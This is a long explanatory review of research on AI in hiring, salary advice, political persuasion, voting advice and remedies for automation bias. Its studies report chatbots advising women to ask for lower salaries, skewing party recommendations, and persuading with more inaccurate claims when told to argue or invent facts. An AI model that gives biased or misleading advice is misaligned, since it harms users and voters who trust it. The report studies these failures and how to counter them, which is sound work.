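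On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject the applicants' request to sue as a class on the other claims. The judge will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions", since recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

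How often recruiters follow the software's recommendations matters for the first argument. Workday resembles the spreadsheet's maker if recruiters regularly overrule the software, but if they nearly always follow it, the recommendation is effectively the decision. Wilson and colleagues' results make the second possibility plausible, but they didn't test Workday's products or its customers' recruiters.

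Workday also points out that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because people join such a lawsuit after employers have rejected them. It would be more useful to compare the share of older applicants who got interviews with and without the features.

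If the case reaches a verdict, it could settle whether companies that sell screening software are legally responsible for the rejections it recommends. A verdict may still leave much of the responsibility with employers, because the court has said that Workday isn't responsible for screening on criteria that an employer chose. If the judge rejects group claims in March, applicants may have to prove their cases individually, which few could afford.

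The lawsuit may not reveal much about how the tools perform. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and it ruled that the company's bias testing of one feature is legally privileged, so the applicants can't see it.

### Salary advice that depends on who is asking

Job seekers use AI too, and its advice can change with their identity. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked models what salary a person should request for a junior or senior job in Denver, in fields such as law and medicine. The question was the same except for a sentence such as "I am a female". Each model answered every version 30 times.

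Of 400 comparisons between pairs of identities, 111 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Women often got lower figures than men. The researchers then combined the identities with the highest and lowest average figures. In 35 of 40 tests, a "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee". That comparison is extreme by design, and a model might take "refugee" as a sign that someone lacks local qualifications, though being a woman is no indication of that.

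In a more dramatic example that spread through the press, ChatGPT's o3 model recommended that a man ask for $400,000 and an otherwise identical woman ask for $280,000 (TechRadar's *Salary advice from AI low-balls women and minorities, says new report*). The paper doesn't list o3 among its five models, so this example is an anecdote, not one of the paper's results.

In another of the paper's tests, models judged whether a user's answer to an exam question was right. Where the results for men and women differed significantly, the model accepted women's answers more often, including wrong ones. An assistant may therefore correct a woman less often than a man, as well as give her a lower salary target.

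Newer models still suggest higher salaries for men. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 80,000 queries to four models and indicated gender only through first names and pronouns. The models suggested $5,820 more for men on average, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama 3.3 to $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a woman's starting salary were $5,820 lower than a male colleague's and both got 3% raises every year, she would earn about $67,000 less over ten years. Employers seldom pay whatever an applicant asks for, so the real loss would probably be smaller.

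When suggesting what to negotiate, the models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and relocation help higher for men, although the queries didn't mention children or preferences. Born and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be predicting what men and women want on average. But an accurate guess about women on average doesn't help a woman without children, and the assistant could ask her what she wants.

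Memory could produce the same difference without the user mentioning her gender. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to help plan her return from maternity leave, and it saves a note. A year later, she asks what salary to request for a new job. With that note in its input, the assistant suggests $120,000 and flexible hours. A man with the same experience gets $126,000 and advice to ask for shares. Her answer looks sensible to her, and she never sees the man's. Sorokovikova and colleagues raise this concern about memory, but they stated the user's identity in the question and didn't test stored notes.

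The employer's AI may have the same bias. When Keita and colleagues had five older models act as recruiters and estimate salaries, the estimates averaged 1% to 3% higher for the male version of a résumé. Part of that gap came from descriptions the researchers had deliberately added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. If an applicant's assistant and an employer's model both suggest low salaries, each side may take the other's figure as confirmation that its own is fair.

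None of these salary studies tested whether people follow the advice. But most people in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment said they had followed an AI's advice on their careers and other personal matters.

### What would show that AI makes hiring better or worse?

An employer could randomly assign vacancies to recruiters with and without AI recommendations, then compare the new employees' performance a year later. This comparison would miss the good applicants whom the AI led recruiters to reject, so the employer would also have to interview a random sample of the rejected applicants. If an AI rejects 900 people and 10 of a random 50 turn out to be as good as those it recommended, it probably rejected about 180 good candidates.

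The employer should report the results separately by race, sex and age, and compare them with its recruiters' own record, not with perfect fairness. It should also measure how often recruiters overrule the AI and whether they are right to. Otherwise, the results could be good only because recruiters follow a good tool, and they might not notice if an update made the tool worse.

Researchers could randomly assign job seekers an assistant that knows their personal details or one that doesn't, then follow both groups until they accept a job. Comparing those jobs would show whether unequal advice leads to unequal pay and conditions.

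## Can AI assistants sway political decisions?

A few minutes of conversation with an AI can change people's political opinions, although no one has shown that this has decided an election. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers instructed the AI to persuade people. An assistant answering a voter's questions usually has no such instruction, but what it mentions or leaves out can still affect their decision.

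The largest experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers assigned each model a position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model.

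Lin and colleagues tested conversations about candidates before real elections. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that in 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by about two to three points out of 100. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump.

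Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found shifts of about ten points, and one on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also found a shift of at least ten points. Americans had probably heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could tell them little new.

A change in these ratings doesn't always change a vote. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 24 will still vote for Trump. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported a change in voting intention (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*). The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This may have made some of them more wary, so a chatbot that hid its purpose might have more influence.

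### More claims and more mistakes

Hackenburg and Tappin's team found that the AI was most persuasive when it gave people a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values worked less well.

But the extra claims were less reliable. Telling the models to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments. The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version.

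The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make more mistakes when they have to produce a lot of supporting evidence. One kind of training made models about five percentage points more accurate without making them detectably less persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasion isn't inevitable.

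In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human experts. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare for about eight hours and offered bonuses for success. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers moved opinions by 6.9 points.

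The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so someone who heard 37 claims got a new one about every 23 seconds and had no time to check them. Even if they weighed the argument carefully, they were still deferring to the AI about the facts.

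### Does it help to know the voter?

The best-known evidence that personal information makes AI more persuasive comes from 600 short online debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people defend an assigned side on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Their opponent was either GPT-4 or another participant. In some debates, the opponent knew the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

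When GPT-4 had personal details about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates between two humans without such details. That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the information it had, so a fairer test of personalisation compares GPT-4 with and without the details. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference on that test, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error. In the corrected results, the odds were 49% higher when GPT-4 had the details, with a 95% interval from 3% lower to 128% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

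Hackenburg and Tappin's team compared personalised and non-personalised AI directly, with far more people. Personalisation added only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point, even though the models had each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Some versions also used nine details such as age and party.

The two studies are compatible, because Salvi's corrected interval includes effects close to zero. The difference in their instructions might also matter. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could have been important to choose an argument that suited the opponent. A model that can offer 20 facts will probably include one that appeals to the opponent even without tailoring. Neither study tested this explanation.

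Lin and colleagues' results also depended on whether an experiment included a non-personalised AI for comparison. According to Yazan and colleagues, personalisation looked like the most effective strategy in an after-the-fact analysis of three experiments in which everyone got a personalised AI. A fourth experiment gave some people an AI that wasn't personalised, and found no significant difference between the two.

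Experiments with written messages show the same pattern. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that people rated AI-written messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their political ideology. People were also willing to donate slightly more to a politician who used matching messages. But the researchers only compared liberal messages with conservative ones, so a good general message may be just as convincing as a matching one.

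Two studies that did compare tailored messages with general ones found no clear benefit from tailoring: *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, which used messages written by GPT-4, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). Argyle and colleagues also found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a general one, whereas the conversations in Hackenburg and Tappin's much larger study were.

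### Asking for information

People who ask an assistant about politics often want an explanation rather than an argument, and they may assume that the explanation is neutral. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of biased explanations by giving 299 American Democrats and Republicans an assistant based on GPT-3.5, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. They didn't test personalisation.

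In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They showed the assistant their plan, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative assistant cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

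The budget study is closer to deference than the debates are, because 48% of participants asked the assistant for its opinion on the budget. Only 54% of those with a biased assistant recognised the bias, and recognising it made no detectable difference to how far they moved. But the study was too small to rule out that recognising the bias gives some protection.

Participants also used the assistant to learn about obscure policies, mostly by asking what they were. Even the neutral assistant moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on two policies that liberals tend to support. One was the Lacey Act, which bans trade in illegally taken wildlife. Someone who has never heard of the law may support it as soon as she learns what it does, so a change of opinion after talking to an assistant doesn't prove that the assistant was biased or that she deferred to it.

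A fair test of an ordinary assistant would compare its users with people who looked up the same question elsewhere. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues cites a study that found conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. It also cites evidence that ordinary conversations with chatbots can shift political views. These findings are compatible, since people often change their minds when they learn something.

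### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

Some voters directly ask AI assistants which party to vote for. About one in ten Dutch citizens said they were likely to ask an AI for election advice, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. Before the election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, online questionnaires that match voters to parties.

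The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025)). Several other parties hardly ever appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

A chatbot can disagree with a voting questionnaire without being wrong, because the questionnaire's results also depend on its designers' choices. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on Smartvote, a Swiss voting tool, in which small changes to the questions or to the measure of similarity substantially changed the tool's recommendations. Candidates can also misreport their positions to match more voters. But a chatbot that overlooks a perfect match is wrong under any measure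 of similarity.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), a newer study of German parties, is more favourable to chatbots. It found that following an AI's advice would bring most people's votes closer to their own policy views, especially for people with little interest in politics or little formal education. Yet the AI recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that compares voters' and parties' positions, giving more weight to the issues each voter cares about. The AI hardly ever recommended two other parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

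Advice can help most of the people who follow it and still distort an election result. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot which party to vote for, and 80 of them are matched with a party that fits their views better than the one they would have chosen. If the other 20 get a worse match and are all sent to the same party, that party gains votes it shouldn't have, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out.

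Americans also used chatbots to research their ballots and decide whom to vote for before the November 2026 midterms (Javaid, 2026, *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*). A day before the vote, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. Factual errors can matter even if they don't change anyone's opinion, since a voter who goes to the wrong polling station may not get to vote.

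The number of people affected is harder to estimate. McQue cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is about a fifth of adults, but their searches may not have been about politics. A survey by the software company Qlik, listed in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), found that American voters trusted chatbots for election information more than they used them. If so, use could grow quickly. Neither survey shows how many people changed their vote.

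### How a small shift could matter

Suppose a million people vote in a two-candidate election, and an AI argues for one candidate. In the American experiment, one person in 25 reported a change in voting intention. Assume, generously, that they all switched to the AI's candidate. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Voters who switch | Change in margin |
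|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to the AI | 40,000 | 80,000 votes (8 points) |
| Only one voter in ten talks to it | 4,000 | 8,000 votes (0.8 points) |
| A third of the effect lasts until election day | 1,333 | 2,667 votes (0.27 points) |
| A rival AI wins back half as many voters | 667 | 1,333 votes (0.13 points) |

The eight-point margin has shrunk to about an eighth of a point. That would still decide a very close election, such as Florida's in 2000, which was officially decided by 537 votes out of almost six million, but most elections aren't that close. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

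The third row uses Lin and colleagues' finding that about a third of the effect remained after a month. In Hackenburg and Tappin's study, 36% to 42% remained after the same period. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted participants again after five to ten months in a later study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A conversation on the day before an election would lose much less of its effect. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

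The second row may be the most important, because the experiments paid people to discuss politics. Outside a study, people who find politics boring can end the chat or never start one. Those who discuss it at length may already have firm opinions.

Voting advice avoids some of these limits. People ask for it when they are about to decide, so the effect has little time to fade, and no rival takes part in the conversation. Suppose 10% of Dutch voters ask a chatbot how to vote, half of them follow its advice, and it recommends one party ten percentage points more often than unbiased advice would. That party would gain 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the vote. This is about three-quarters of a seat in the 150-seat lower house, where one seat can matter in close coalition negotiations.

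### Who could steer it?

Developers have the easiest access to voters, because people already bring questions to their assistants. Hackenburg and Wagner's team point out that companies that build the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models argue for. A company could also bias its assistant by accident. Atkinson and Saproza warn that the biases they found are "extremely difficult to trace", so even the developer might not know where they came from.

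Outsiders can test for such a bias by posing as many invented voters, but this is harder if the chatbot's answers depend on what it remembers about each user. The experiments on memory showed that some models also shift their political explanations towards a user's own views, which would entrench opinions on all sides rather than favour one party.

A campaign could use a small open model to avoid any limits that a large company puts on political persuasion. Hackenburg and Tappin's team had such a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, which matched the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Some campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters.

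A campaign that uses a chatbot to persuade voters has to get them to reply, and its opponents can buy the same technology. A developer's influence through a biased assistant is harder to counter, because voters chose the assistant themselves and consult it in private.

Governments could use either route. A foreign government could run persuasive chatbots under false names, but it would face the same problem of getting people to reply. A country's own government could press a few companies to change how their assistants describe its record. The assistants wouldn't need to say anything false. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the liberal and conservative assistants used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as safety or fairness.

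## What reduces mistaken deference?

A remedy for automation bias should make people reject more of an AI's wrong answers without making them reject more of its right ones. Remedies that make people reject more of both can leave them less accurate.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers varied how finely they broke the advice down and whether they added a written explanation. These changes affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told its right advice from its wrong. People rejected about 28% of the right advice (20.8% of all trials) and about 39% of the wrong advice (9.7% of all trials).

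Participants were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always copied the AI. When an adviser is right three times as often as it is wrong, overriding it improves accuracy only if people are more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. These participants were only 1.4 times as likely, so making them more suspicious without helping them spot errors would have lowered their accuracy further.

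People can learn which adviser to trust if they see the right answer after each question, but assistants can seldom provide this feedback. Designers have therefore looked for ways to make people think before they accept an answer.

### Answering before seeing the advice

People who have to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion will at least notice when it disagrees with them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this requirement and two other "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt quick acceptance. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates.

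In the first design, people made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI.

When the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates, 64% of people who were immediately shown its suggestion made the same mistake, compared with 48% of those with a forcing design. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people without an AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

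Across all the meals, forcing made no detectable difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Given how much better they did with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. This rough estimate suggests that forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's correct advice as well as its incorrect advice.

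The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting half a minute. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 for the simpler ones.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, those people picked both the right ingredient to replace and its best replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the right ingredient to replace, so the evidence that forcing helps one group more is mixed.

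Later results are mixed too. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared doctors who gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's with doctors who saw the AI's first. The seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Both groups then got a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, and could discuss the case with the AI.

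Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer averaged 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored 87% on its own, so doctors who deferred to it more would usually have scored higher, which doesn't make seeing its answer first the safer order. Answering first might work better in a trial where the AI gave more wrong advice.

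The trial also showed a problem with giving the AI the doctor's answer first. Although the researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Some doctors therefore got their own diagnoses back as a second opinion. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI answer before it receives the doctor's assessment. That is harder with an assistant that has memory, because it may already have stored the user's view from an earlier conversation.

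Answering first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. People who started without a chatbot wrote better essays than people who had one from the start when they were given 30 minutes, but worse essays when they were given 10. The experiment measured essay quality, not how often people accepted wrong advice, but it suggests that forcing people to start alone could backfire when they are in a hurry, which is often why they turned to an assistant.

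### Giving a reason for each decision

Making people explain why they accept or reject a suggestion has produced the clearest evidence of reduced reliance on bad suggestions without reduced reliance on good ones. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One bad suggestion relied on a made-up or misapplied theory with fake references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

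The main comparison covered 129 students. Some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write a justification.

| Suggestions accepted | No justification | Written justification |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |

The gap between the two kinds of suggestion grew from 16 to 45 percentage points, so the students hadn't just become more suspicious overall. They still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their justifications were superficial. Some students who tried to judge a suggestion didn't know enough about the subject to do it well.

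The number of justifications people must write to avoid one bad suggestion depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment, half of the suggestions were flawed and the requirement cut their acceptance by 24 percentage points, so students wrote about eight justifications for each bad suggestion they avoided. If only 5% of the suggestions were flawed and the effect stayed the same, they would write about 83. Few people would do that for an email, though it might be worthwhile for a contract or a prescription. People who had to write justifications every day might also start pasting in the same sentence each time.

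A simpler change would be to stop making careless acceptance so easy. Tao and colleagues point out that assistants typically list many revisions and then ask whether to apply them all. Saying yes takes one click, but choosing among the revisions means reading each one and acting on it separately. An assistant could ask about the important changes one at a time and group the spelling corrections together.

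### Explanations and sources

Explanations tend to make people follow an AI more, whether it is right or wrong, but links to sources can help them tell the difference. Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions after seeing an answer from a fictional AI. They varied whether the AI's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

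| Gave the same answer as the AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources instead of an explanation cut agreement with wrong answers by ten points. It also seemed to raise agreement with right answers by six points, but that increase could have been due to chance.

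More reliance on every answer isn't necessarily bad. In this experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 11.0 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when the AI was wrong. If p is the share of answers the AI gets right, explanations help on average when

p × 11.0 > (1 − p) × 4.6

This holds for any p above about 0.29, so an assistant that is usually right should explain its answers, even though the explanations make its mistakes more convincing.

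Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. Some of that difference may arise because careful people were more likely to click, and they are probably better at these questions anyway. Across all the questions, those who clicked took roughly two minutes instead of one.

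The sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate. Made-up sources could increase mistaken deference, because people who saw sources were more confident in their final answers even when the AI was wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who unknowingly submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. The citations probably made the brief look better researched, but looking up any of them would have exposed the problem.

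Some of the AI's explanations also contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, the AI said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other differences between the questions may explain the gap. An assistant could highlight contradictions that a second model finds, but this would help less as models become more consistent, because consistent answers can still be wrong.

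Explanations are most useful when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. A reader can check the Brazil answer with one division. But if an assistant explains why a pension withdrawal is tax-free, checking the explanation may take as long as working out the tax.

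### A warning light for doubtful advice

An assistant could also warn people which answers most need checking. After finding that planted errors misled AI-trained physicians, Qazi and his team tested such a warning in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026.

Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of them. The control group saw the recommendations as plain text. The other group got a two-part nudge. They were told how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, and they saw a percentage and a coloured light beside each recommendation, based on how confident three models were in it.

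According to the trial's registration, the three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. Even the green light came with a standard warning about relying on AI.

Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. That figure averages all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the nudge reduced only reliance on flawed advice. If the nudge made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, it raised scores in the three with flawed advice by about 15 points. But it could have raised scores in the cases with sound advice, by giving physicians more confidence in that advice, or lowered them slightly.

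The intervention was described as a nudge, but besides reminding physicians to be careful, the light gave them a second opinion on each recommendation from three other AI assessments. Physicians who paid more attention to a red light were still deferring to AI, though in a more useful way. The trial didn't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The light probably mattered more, because ChatGPT's average accuracy can't show which recommendation is wrong.

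This kind of warning would probably work less well in a hospital than it did with planted errors. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so a model that could produce the right diagnosis could detect the change. When an error arises naturally, the models may share it. If GPT-5.1 misdiagnoses a rare disease, it may also give that diagnosis a high confidence rating, and so may the other two models if they were trained on similar material. The light would then be green or orange when the physician most needed a red one. A warning light, like a hedge, helps only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

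A better test would use the models' own mistakes and report results separately for sound and flawed advice. It should also run for months, because a physician who keeps seeing red lights on good advice will probably learn to ignore them.

### Does AI training help?

There is little evidence that teaching people about AI's mistakes, a popular remedy, prevents over-reliance. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken a course on using AI critically, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Physicians in the second trial also had training, with a required minimum of ten hours, and the nudge still improved their scores.

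Warnings and general knowledge don't seem to be enough to prevent mistaken deference. Students in Skitka's flight simulator obeyed most of the false prompts despite her warnings. The students in Tao and colleagues' study took a course that regularly discussed technologies such as generative AI, but they still accepted most of the flawed suggestions when they didn't have to justify their decisions.

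People who think they understand AI well may rely on it more. In the Harborview experiment, Yazan and colleagues found that participants who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they trusted its competence less. Perhaps frequent users know about AI's faults but follow it out of habit. However, the budget question had no right answer, so following the assistant wasn't necessarily a mistake. People's ratings of their own literacy may also measure confidence more than knowledge.

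Training might work better if it resembled the experiments in which people learned from feedback. A hospital could give new doctors 50 old cases with an AI's real recommendations, have them decide which to follow, and then reveal the diagnoses. They would learn where this particular system fails, which a lecture on automation bias can't teach them. To test the training, the hospital could give it to half the doctors first and compare how often each group followed right and wrong advice.

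### A legal duty to stay alert

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, along with some AI in products such as medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

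The power to override a system matters because a clerk without it can't correct anything. The duty concerning awareness is weaker, since people in several experiments followed an adviser they knew could be wrong. Article 14 also sets no standard for how many mistakes overseers must catch. A company could meet the duty on paper with a warning and a training video, although a regulator might reasonably decide that this isn't *effective* oversight.

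Nobody will know for some time how regulators interpret it, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, they won't cover most conversations with a general assistant about a quarrel or a headache, because the duties depend on what a system is for.

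Lawmakers could instead make the overseer responsible for the outcome, on the theory that people check more carefully when they will be blamed for mistakes. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 Chinese physicians. For each of ten written cases, the physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change their diagnosis if it differed from the advice.

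| What physicians were told | Final diagnoses that were right |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depended on the case, with a reminder when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference. Equal responsibility seemed to lower accuracy, though that could have been due to chance, and it made physicians' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Only the reminders at moments of disagreement clearly helped. Both the equal-responsibility group and the reminder group agreed with the AI more often than the control group did, so the reminders didn't work by making physicians more sceptical. They may have helped physicians judge better when to change their minds.

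Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. The threat was also imaginary. A doctor who could really lose her licence might check more carefully, or she might follow the AI because that is easier to defend in court.

### When is a score the decision?

A company can't avoid legal limits on automated decisions just by having a person approve them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

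The word "solely" seems to leave an easy loophole. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a low score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case when the score was low. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the scoring agency could say that it didn't make the decision and the bank often couldn't explain the score.

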